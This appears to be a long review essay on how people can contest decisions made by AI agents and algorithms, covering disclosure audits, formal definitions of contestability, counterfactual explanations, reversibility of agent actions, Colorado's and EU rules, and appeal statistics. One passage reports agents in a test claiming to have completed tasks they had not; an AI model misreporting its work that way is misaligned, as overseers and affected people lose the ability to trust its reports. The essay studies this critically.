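Part of this contrast comes from the method. A document entered the sample only if it revealed at least one mechanism that mediates between the model and the outside world, which favours tool mediation. The strict threshold also contributes, because counting partial evidence raises contestability from 1 document to 29 and recovery from 2 to 40, compared with 55 for tool mediation and 60 for traces. One person did the primary coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check by a second coder. They chose the documents for their detail, not as a representative sample, and warn that the counts do not show how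 many agents lack these controls. Research papers also concentrate on what is technically new, so a company's complaints procedure is more likely to appear in its terms of service than in a paper.

Contestability still ranks last on either way of counting. The one clear example came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, not from a description of a working agent. Thirty of the documents clearly showed effects on third parties, but few of these included a procedure that third parties could use. The audit is decent evidence that people who write about agents explain the agents' capabilities much more fully than the options people have for responding to them.

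The AI Agent Index covers 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety information was missing much more often, for 135 of 240 entries. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for only five, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

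The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their findings. Some of the products will have changed since. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as one that only screens job applicants. Better disclosure of this kind would mostly help buyers and regulators, because an applicant could read every safety test the vendor had run and still not know why the agent rejected her.

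### Who may demand an answer?

For Baum and colleagues, a decision is inspectable only if its records are available and certain people are recognised as having the power to demand a justification. They draw on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis, in which one person's legal position always corresponds to another's. Someone answerable for a decision is liable to a demand for justification, and those with the corresponding power can oblige her to respond by asking.

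In their example, the neglected students and a collaborator whose confidential work the agent mishandled have standing. They are entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed, and even if the research leader did everything her role required. She might justify the refusals, offer an excuse, argue that the harm was outside her responsibilities, deny that the agent caused it, or apologise. But she can't decline to answer just because there is no technical explanation.

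Who has standing depends on whose interests the agenda should protect, given the duties that come with the delegator's role. This criterion works well for a supervisor and her students, but an employer's duties to applicants are more open to dispute. If the employer's role includes considering every application fairly, all four hundred applicants have standing, but the employer might reply that it owes them only what discrimination law requires. The shop that an agent skipped has an even weaker claim, since few people think shoppers must be fair to shops. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who supervises one or more agents, so applying it to an institution such as an employer goes further than they do.

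They also connect inspectability to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. That article provides for the people who oversee a high-risk system, rather than those affected by its decisions, to understand its capacities and limits and monitor how it operates. In hiring, the overseers would normally work for the employer.

### When nobody has to respond

Someone with standing and a good record of the decision may still fail to get it changed. Baum and colleagues accept that inspectability alone does not make a decision contestable, because people also need institutions that recognise their standing and the resources to use it. Whether anyone has to review a complaint depends on separate legal rights. Publicity can sometimes make up for a missing right, since a company may correct an embarrassing mistake to protect its reputation even when no law requires it to. This is more likely to help a large group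 of applicants with press coverage than a single applicant.

Shi and DiFranzo think visible records can make matters worse by making an organisation look accountable while leaving the people affected to find and prove its errors, often when it is too late to reverse them. They describe an airline agent whose log records every call to the booking system. If the agent makes a mistake, another traveller on the same booking, who never used it, may suffer the consequences and have no way to dispute them.

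Passi and Singh advise against relying on an agent's explanation of its actions in place of the log, because a model's account of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and even a coherent explanation may not help a reviewer. The system that acted may also be the one that checks the result and reports it as correct. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not. An applicant who receives an agent's explanation of her rejection would therefore have to check it against the log, which the employer holds.

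## What must a challenge show to overturn a decision?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that it would have approved her if she earned $5,000 more a year. She can find a better-paid job and apply again, which computer scientists call recourse. Or she can contest the refusal by arguing that the bank should have approved her as she is.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, quote Ustun and colleagues' definition of recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision "through actionable input variables." Venkatasubramanian and Alfano have pointed out that this assumes the decision was correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns a future decision and contestation a past one, so they require different information. Someone who wants a better result next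 time needs to know what she can change, such as by getting another internship, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether her race or age affected the result. Recourse also doesn't reduce a bank's power over an applicant, and a bank that advises people on what to change can influence how they live.

A person who knows why a bank refused her may still be unable to challenge the decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines telling a person that her risk score was 0.73. She may understand the decision, but she cannot check the score, try out alternatives or produce evidence against it. What she would have to prove depends on what counts as a wrong decision.

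### Three versions of one decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares three decisions about the same person. In each, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

The normatively correct decision depends on something the bank wants to know but cannot observe, which is whether applicant i will repay. If she will, y(i) is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

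d*(i) = y(i)

"Normatively" refers only to the bank's own aims, which may or may not be morally good.

Since the bank can't see the future, it has to go by probabilities. Let x be the true facts about the applicant, of the kinds the bank considers, such as her income and debts. Let p(x) be the real probability that someone with those facts repays. The bank also chooses a threshold, τ (tau), which settles how much risk of a mistake it will accept. The epistemically correct decision is then:

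d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0

The bank doesn't know p(x), and its file may contain errors. What it has is a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃. The actual decision is therefore:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise 0

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*(i), and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x).

Say the bank's threshold is 0.80 and the model puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.73, so the bank refuses. Its file shows debts of $14,000, but $10,000 of that belongs to another woman with the same name. Among people with the applicant's true record, 84% repay. Then p(x) is 0.84, and the refusal is epistemically contestable, because the bank should have approved her by its own tolerance for risk. If she would in fact have repaid, the refusal is normatively contestable too. Neither kind of error guarantees the other, as the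 possible cases show:

| Real chance of repayment | Would she repay? | Epistemically contestable? | Normatively contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.84 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.76 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.76 | No | No | No |

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which cover everyone whose record lies within a small distance of the applicant's. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if d̂ and d differ for at least one of these records, and a model is "somewhere inaccurate" if p̂ and p differ for at least one. When the applicant's own record is accurate, an epistemic error in her case implies both, because her record is in this group and a wrong decision requires a wrong estimate. Neither level implies an epistemic error in her case, however. Almost every model is wrong about somebody, so an error about someone similar gives the bank little reason to reverse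 this refusal.

### What an explanation can reveal

Selbst and Barocas hoped that people could find errors by comparing a model's explanations with common sense. One popular kind of explanation is the counterfactual, which describes a similar case that would have had a different result, such as the same applicant with $5,000 more income. To examine Selbst and Barocas's idea, Freiesleben and colleagues looked for counterfactuals in the German Credit dataset, which contains 1,000 loan records. They found a refused applicant who had requested 1,344 and would have been approved if they had requested 38 more.

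This is an extreme case, since they picked the closest such pair among all the refused applicants. The model was also poor. It got about 68% of the test cases right, while approving everybody would have got about 70% right. Still, most people expect nearly identical applicants to get the same answer, so the pair suggests that the model made a mistake, but it doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong.

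An applicant can find a real error in a bank's model and still have no claim to a loan. In an invented example, close to one that Freiesleben and colleagues use in their proofs, each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals her real chance of repaying, and the bank lends if it estimates that chance to be above 0.5. Its faulty model gives an estimate of 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and no loan, while one with a score of 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The bank should have refused both, because each has a real chance of repaying below 0.5.

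LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a person's record and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights indicate which facts raised or lowered the estimate. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, LIME's formula showed that asking for more money helped, the opposite of what most people would expect. If the formula fits the model closely enough, a conflict like this shows that some of the nearby estimates are wrong, but the decisions may all be right. At the invented bank, an applicant with a score of 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80, and the estimates fall as scores rise. But everybody whose score is within 0.1 of hers has a real chance above 0.5, so they should all get loans, and they do.

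The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that almost guarantees the result for similar people. One model refused all 83 applicants in its training data who wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months and had certain kinds of checking account. Ten of them had savings that met a rule of thumb for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a conflict, too, reveals only an error somewhere. Their argument is less convincing here, because if the rule of thumb is correct and covers the applicant, her refusal must be wrong. Their counterexample avoids this by placing her just outside the rule of thumb. If the rule of thumb did cover her, it would prove her case without the Anchor, and the dispute would be about whether the rule of thumb is correct.

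Common sense can also be mistaken. A bank may rightly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old with the same finances, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The applicant with the wrong debts on file has the best kind of evidence, because once she proves that $10,000 of the debt isn't hers, the bank can rerun its model with the right figure. If the estimate comes out at 0.84, the bank can defend its refusal only by rejecting its own model's estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data on file about them and to try the model with a limited number of other inputs, which they call what-if access. Huang and Grote also think that showing people their records works better than explanations in this case. A counterfactual explanation would have alerted the applicant to the error only if it mentioned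 her debts.

Suppose that the file is correct and her real chance of repaying is 76%, so the refusal is epistemically correct. But she has just signed a permanent employment contract, which the model has no field for, and people with her record and a permanent contract repay 88% of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues call a new fact e overruling evidence if adding it changes the decision, so that d(x, e) differs from d(x). Their own example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know, and prove that decisions based on more evidence do not produce more normative errors on average.

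The proof assumes ideal estimates, and it holds for a simple count of errors only when the threshold is 0.5. By using a threshold of 0.80, the bank in effect treats one default as four times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 82% chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them, and 18 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 74% chance. The bank now lends only to the first group, of whom five default, and refuses the second, of whom 37 would have repaid. Its errors rise from 18 to 42, but its losses, with each default counted four times, fall from 72 to 57. More evidence improves the bank's decisions by its own measure, but it can also lead the bank to wrongly refuse more people.

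Overruling evidence is also hard to use. The bank usually has no model that can weigh an employment contract, so the applicant must argue that it raises her chances of repaying enough to overturn the decision. She will naturally leave out anything that counts against her. Some applicants have no such evidence. For example, if someone would repay only because she is going to win the lottery, nobody can know that when the bank decides.

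The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers with which training starts, and models that perform equally well overall can disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 35 of them would approve the applicant. If she deserves approval, 65 models are wrong about her, and if she deserves refusal, 35 are. Either way, the share of wrong models is at least the smaller of the two shares:

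θ = min(share that approves, share that refuses) = 0.35

A model drawn at random from the hundred has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her, but that isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong. If she deserves refusal, all 65 models that refuse her are right, including the one the bank used. Because the models disagree, her result depended on an arbitrary choice of model. That seems a good reason for someone at the bank to look at her application again, but it doesn't settle what they should decide.

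### Is a serious doubt enough?

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review. They require only enough evidence to start a review for a decision to be contestable, so in their view an explanation can sometimes be enough.

Huang and Grote's clearest case is discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, he has grounds for a challenge even if the employer's prediction about him was accurate. More often, a counterfactual like this is not enough by itself. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Huang and Grote argue that he had to show not only that he would have got an interview with a better score, but also that his illness had lowered the score and that it had little to do with the work.

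People can also use a counterfactual to work out which facts to bring. In another example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't have if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual reveals the assumption that fails in his case, and his diagnosis is then what they would call overruling evidence.

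Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because a decision usually has many, and an institution that fears a complaint can choose one that gives no grounds for it. Checking each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination, since a model might reject a woman of colour who would have succeeded only if she had been both white and a man. Three characteristics with two possible values each give seven combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore want people to ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They would limit the number of questions because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

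This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, so the two accounts differ less in practice than in theory. Freiesleben and colleagues are right that a counterfactual rarely proves a particular decision wrong. But an employer that requires proof before reviewing a decision is asking applicants for evidence that often only a review could produce.

### Challenging the standard itself

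The formal account holds decision-makers to their own standards and deliberately leaves out challenges to those standards. For example, it leaves out a student who admits that she used AI in an exam but argues that the school shouldn't punish it, or one who argues that the school's threshold leads to too many false accusations. Past discrimination can also affect the probabilities themselves. If employers have long underpaid a group, its members may really default on loans more often, so refusing them a loan can be justified by the evidence and still be unjust.

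This omission matters a great deal to a mother rejected for a job because of a gap in her CV. If the employer defines a good employee as one who has worked without a break, her rejection is normatively correct in this terminology.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, have a broader idea of what people should be able to contest. They reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and drew from it a framework for designing AI systems that stay open to human intervention from the first plans onwards. It has five features:

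- built-in safeguards, such as a second system that checks decisions and refers disagreements to a person
- controls for correcting or overriding a decision
- explanations, which should include why the organisation considers the decision a good one
- human review on request
- documents that let outsiders examine the whole system

Six practices accompany these. Developers should assess likely harms in advance, debate the design with the people it will affect, test the system before release, monitor it afterwards, train its users and allow independent oversight. The debate matters most for the mother, because it would let people like her object to the rule about gaps before an agent applied it. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can become a formality, and that differences in power may prevent participants from changing anything.

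They also say a reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, have access to more information than the system supplied, and answer the person's arguments instead of merely noting her complaint. Groups should be able to appeal together. If the challenge succeeds, the person should get a new decision, a reversal or compensation.

Huang and Grote find this conception too broad, because information that justifies using a system on a whole population may be of little help to one person with a complaint. That is a fair point about explanations, but it leaves the mother without a remedy, since her complaint is about a policy that affects her. Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as preliminary, and researchers' recommendations don't show that these measures work together in a real organisation.

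According to Stewart, a challenge can fail because the person lacks a reason for the decision, evidence to test it, somewhere to take her complaint, a standard by which the reviewer must judge it, or a remedy if she wins. If a credit bureau admits an error but never updates its records, she has no remedy, however good her evidence was.

### When the decision is a series of steps

The formal definitions suit a credit score, which depends on a fixed set of facts. A screening agent gathers some of its facts as it works, and may never open the portfolio that an applicant linked to. Someone has to establish which facts the agent should have looked for before anyone can say what decision the applicant's record justified.

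An early mistake, such as a misread job title, also carries over into later steps. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent typically leaves no record of the assumptions it made. Changing another line of the applicant's CV and starting again won't reveal the mistake. Someone would have to correct the step where it happened and let the agent continue from there.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this kind of replay to measure how well observers can diagnose and prevent agents' failures. In its live oversight test, set in a simulated office, an AI supervisor sees each irreversible action before the agent takes it. The supervisor may replace one action per run, after which the agent continues alone.

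One replay would prove little because agents can be inconsistent. Suppose an employer reruns the rest of the screening twenty times each with the misread title and the correct one. If the agent invites the applicant twice with the misread title and fifteen times with the correct one, the misreading very probably cost her the interview. If it invites her nine times in both cases, the title made no difference, but her rejection was largely a matter of chance, as it is when equally good models disagree. Replay is less reliable when the agent has dealt with the outside world, because websites change and people may answer differently.

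### What can the employer still reverse?

Even if the applicant proves her case, the agent will already have acted. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the information it is working from) and the changes it has made to the world. An operator can always restore the context to an earlier point but can only partly reverse the changes to the world. An employer could delete the misread job title from the agent's context, but the applicant would still have received the rejection email.

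In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. If an agent sends an applicant's medical details to the wrong company, for example, no backup can undo this.

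Undoing a decision can also harm someone else. When Waghmare and Sufi restored earlier copies of text files, they removed the agent's edits and any work another person had added since. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. Similarly, the employer can easily reinstate a job application, but if another candidate has accepted the job, giving it to the applicant would mean taking it from someone who did nothing wrong.

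Compensation is the usual alternative to overturning a decision. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action as compensable if the difference that remains after compensation is limited and the principal accepts it. In hiring, the principal would be the employer, so an action could meet this definition even if the applicant did not consider the matter repaired. A test of contestability therefore needs to include the applicant's judgment as well.

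It is hard to say how much of what agents do is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the class that is hardest to reverse. But these labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, only 75 of the ratings matched.

A correction must also cover what the agent has stored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should include the agent's original memory and the summaries made from it. Otherwise, a screening agent that recorded the applicant as unqualified might reject her next application because of a note the employer has already admitted was wrong.

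The remedy she can get therefore depends heavily on when she complains. Before the interviews, the employer can put her back in the ranking or add an eleventh interview to the ten it has planned. Once it has hired someone, it can correct its records, pay her compensation or consider her for the next vacancy. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that organisations work out in advance which actions they could reverse, compensate for or pause, and require more evidence and independent review before an agent does anything they could not repair. An employer could follow this advice by holding back the agent's rejections for a week and keeping the vacancy open while applicants check what the agent has recorded about them.

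## Who has a right to challenge, and how often does it work?

An applicant who finds a misread job title in an agent's log still has to get the employer to look at the error. Whether the employer must do so depends on where she lives, how much the agent contributed to the rejection, and sometimes the kind of business.

### How automated does the decision have to be?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an employer can argue that a person decided if a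 recruiter glanced at the agent's ranking of applicants before sending the rejections.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a screening agent's ranking could count as a decision if the recruiter just invites the top ten. The case would be harder if the recruiter read all four hundred CVs and happened to agree with the agent.

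Later laws set the threshold in different places:

| Law | Who may use it | What triggers it | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The person the decision is about | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, based on contract or consent | A human acting for the organisation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The person the decision is about | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A human acting for the organisation |
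| EU Platform Work Directive (2024) | Platform workers and, where national law allows, their representatives | A decision that an automated system took or supported, such as suspending an account | The platform, in writing and within two weeks |
| EU AI Act, Article 86, as adopted in 2024 | A person whom the decision seriously affects | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The deployer, which owes an explanation but no review |
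| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | The individual the decision is about | An unfavourable decision in one of seven areas that an automated output materially influenced | A trained person whom the deployer chooses |

Article 86 gives a right to inspect, so someone who receives an explanation needs another law to get the decision changed. The Platform Work Directive is more generous, since a driver doesn't have to show that software acted alone. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and a driver's position will depend partly on her country's version. None of these laws helps a shop that a shopping agent doesn't choose.

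### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions that companies make from 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as a lighter regime.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets people ask for a human review of unfavourable decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. This right applies if a system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that it applies even if a human checks every output first. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example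 of an employer that ranks several hundred applicants with an AI tool and mainly interviews those with the highest scores. The ranking may have materially influenced the result, even though a manager made the final choice.

California's rules, which businesses must also follow from January 2027, apply more narrowly. According to Taft Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

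In Colorado, the reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to overturn the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence, which in hiring would presumably include the CV, and must not defer to the system's output by default. She also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. The statute sets demanding conditions but doesn't require her to answer the applicant's arguments, although Alfrink and colleagues thought such a response essential.

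A company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." An employer that has rejected 390 people might say it cannot afford 390 reviews. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules on when a company can decline a request, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports. A separate right to correct inaccurate personal data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could have a wrong job title corrected but couldn't use this right to dispute a low leadership score.

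EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt. The human review rules largely exempt hospitals and health insurers covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they act as employers. Other insurers count as compliant if they follow a separate Colorado insurance law. Advertising, search and product recommendations are also excluded.

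Even a successful request may come too late. The statute gives the employer thirty days to explain a rejection, and draft rules from August 2026 would have given it another 45 days to complete a review, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). So an applicant could wait 75 days, plus the time she took to send her request, and by then someone else would probably have the job. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that a second draft, in October, would have made the employer pause the rejection where possible while it corrected her data. That would protect her better than a faster review that still ended after the job was filled.

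If the employer ignores her, she cannot sue it for breaking this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must normally give the company sixty days to fix it before he takes action, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The applicant keeps any claim she already had under discrimination law, but an employer can misread a job title without discriminating against anyone.

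The attorney general's department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for a twelve-month delay or a grace period. Applicants have a different reason to dislike the promise, since a careless refusal to review a case is probably neither egregious nor intentional.

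Applicants could have a right in January that nobody can yet enforce. Colorado adopted its final rules in November, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI company xAI then had 28 days to ask a federal court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request.

### Who should hear the appeal?

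Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says a credible appeal needs three things: people can easily bring a challenge, an impartial reviewer considers it, and a successful challenge leads to effective redress. He wants published timelines, reviewers who can get the information they need, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result.

Colorado's law does fairly well on access. Companies must explain the process in their rejection notices and make the notices reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. The law does less well on impartiality, because the employer picks the reviewer, who may be its own employee. On redress, the law provides for reconsideration of one decision, so the rule behind that decision can stay in force.

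Independent review doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can take a dispute about a social media platform's moderation to a certified outside body, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. The Colorado reviewer, by contrast, can change the decision but answers to the organisation that made it.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at Colorado's public hearing in October disagreed about how to recognise a meaningful review. One question was whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Outcomes alone are a poor guide, because a reviewer who upholds 95% of rejections may be rubber-stamping them, or the agent may have been right 95% of the time. An employer could test this by adding files with known errors to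 the reviewer's caseload and counting how many the reviewer catches.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 participants to judge loan decisions that varied in explanation, human oversight and the chance to contest the result. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when people could contest the decision, and thought the lender had informed people better when it gave an explanation. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

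That last result raises doubts about laws that rely on a human in the process, but the participants were judging a scenario and not their own loans. The experiment also measured how fair a procedure seemed, not whether it corrected mistakes. In principle, a lender could improve its fairness ratings by offering appeals that it never grants, at least until applicants learned that none succeed.

Abiri writes about legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that people subject to a power believe its holder exercises it rightfully. He cites Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say and received reasons they understand. Abiri doesn't think good procedure is enough, though. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, publishes reasoned opinions and may make those decisions less arbitrary, but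 it cannot justify one company having so much power over public speech.

### When is an appeal worth the trouble?

Most people won't use a right that costs them more than they expect to get from it. Let p be a person's estimate of her chance of winning, S the value of what she would win, and c the cost of trying, including her time. If she cares only about the result, she appeals when:

p × S > c

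Suppose a shop's agent refuses a customer a $60 refund. She thinks an appeal has an even chance of succeeding, so it is worth $30 to her. If it would take two hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, it would use $40 of her time, so she doesn't appeal. For a $600 refund, the same appeal would be worth $300, and she would go ahead. Some people complain on principle, though, and others never learn that they can.

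A customer's estimate p depends on what she can see. If she receives no reason for the refusal, she may assume the shop knows something she doesn't and give up on a case she would have won. Better inspection can therefore lead to more appeals even if the appeal process doesn't change.

If the shop's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of $60 each, and fifty customers appeal and win, the shop pays back $3,000 and keeps $57,000. Even though every appeal succeeded, the shop has little financial reason to repair the agent unless the wrong refusals drive customers away.

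### What a reversal rate leaves out

The best-known figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public insurance to older and some disabled people, often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health-policy research organisation, the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures cover all denials, whether made by a person or by software, so they don't measure AI decisions specifically.

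Reversals amount to 0.117 × 0.817, or about 9.6%, of all denials. If every appeal reached the right result, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98% (9.6% plus 88.3%), if every unappealed denial was wrong. The reversal rate therefore doesn't show that four in five denials were wrong.

People choose which denials to appeal, and the formula above suggests that they pick those they expect to win, so appealed denials would be wrong more often than the average denial. But some people with excellent cases may be too ill or too discouraged to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and includes it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had.

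Appeals don't reveal errors in the patient's favour, because nobody appeals an approval. Measuring the error rate among all decisions would require reviewing a random sample of them, including approvals and unchallenged denials. Still, 88% of denials go unchallenged and most challenges succeed, so many people have probably given up approvals they could have won.

Colorado may not produce a reversal rate. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the actions he has brought and the chances he has given companies to fix violations. The statute doesn't require him to report how many people requested a human review or how many of them got a different decision.

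### How organisations respond to a challenge

Formal appeals are only one way to contest a decision. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who had built, used or governed an AI system. They found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the press, and kept adding cases until new ones revealed nothing different. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half.

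This method is good for finding out what happens in disputes, but it can't show how often people win, because disputes that reach the news are unusual and most ignored emails never become case studies. The sample also extends well beyond decisions about individuals, to matters such as military contracts and data centres.

Organisations often start by denying responsibility. Air Canada argued that its website chatbot, which had misled a customer, was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", and a vendor of hiring software said that only its clients made hiring decisions. When UnitedHealth was sued over an algorithm used in coverage decisions, it said that the tool only advised human decision-makers. That defence resembles the gap in the GDPR, since the person affected has to show how much the human really decided, usually without having seen the decision made.

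They may also deny or play down the harm. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to allocate home care under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, officials emphasised that some recipients had gained hours, though nearly half had lost a substantial number. The officials defended the system as more objective than human assessors. They also argued that people should exhaust the agency's own appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. An internal appeal can become an obstacle if an organisation insists that people finish it first.

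Arkansas also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the whole system, although it eventually abandoned the algorithm. This makes sense for the organisation, because an exception costs less than a reform and removes the person with the strongest reason to complain from the dispute. An organisation's generous treatment of people who appeal is therefore weak evidence of how it treats everyone else.

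Secrecy can block a challenge before it begins, but people who lack the evidence to prove an error may still be able to prove that they had no fair way to look for one. Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The plaintiffs, who had lost benefits, switched from arguing that the formula was wrong to arguing that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Fourteen years after the dispute began, the state still hadn't fully put the replacement in place.

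Other disputes ended within a year. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades in 2020, and Stanford University faced similar protests over an algorithm that allocated COVID-19 vaccines. In these cases the harm was immediate, everyone could see which institution had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative. Publicity helped, but Pi and colleagues found that it couldn't make up for the lack of an alternative or for weak enforcement. For instance, European data protection authorities have repeatedly fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in the EU.

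A job applicant has some of the advantages the students had. She knows which employer rejected her, and the employer could easily have a person reread her CV. But the students all got their grades on the same day and could compare them, whereas rejected applicants rarely know who the others are.

### Should the injured person have to complain?

The main objection to appeal rights is that they leave the work to the person harmed by the mistake. She has to notice it, find the evidence and persist when the organisation denies it. Pi and colleagues point out that even if the denial eventually fails, she has already spent time and money fighting it. People with little of either will tend to appeal less, so a system that corrects errors only on request will correct more of them for the well-off.

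Defenders can reply that appealing is getting easier. If an AI assistant writes the refund complaint in fifteen minutes, the cost of the customer's effort falls from $40 to $5, and her expected gain of $30 makes the appeal worthwhile. If all 1,000 customers appeal and win, the shop has to pay back the whole $60,000 and no longer profits from its agent's mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the shop handles appeals as before, but the shop might have another agent reject them, or demand documents that take an hour to find. In Colorado, a large number of requests could strengthen an employer's claim that human review isn't commercially reasonable. An assistant also can't supply evidence that only the employer holds. An assistant probably helps most with small disputes in which the customer already has what she needs, such as a receipt.

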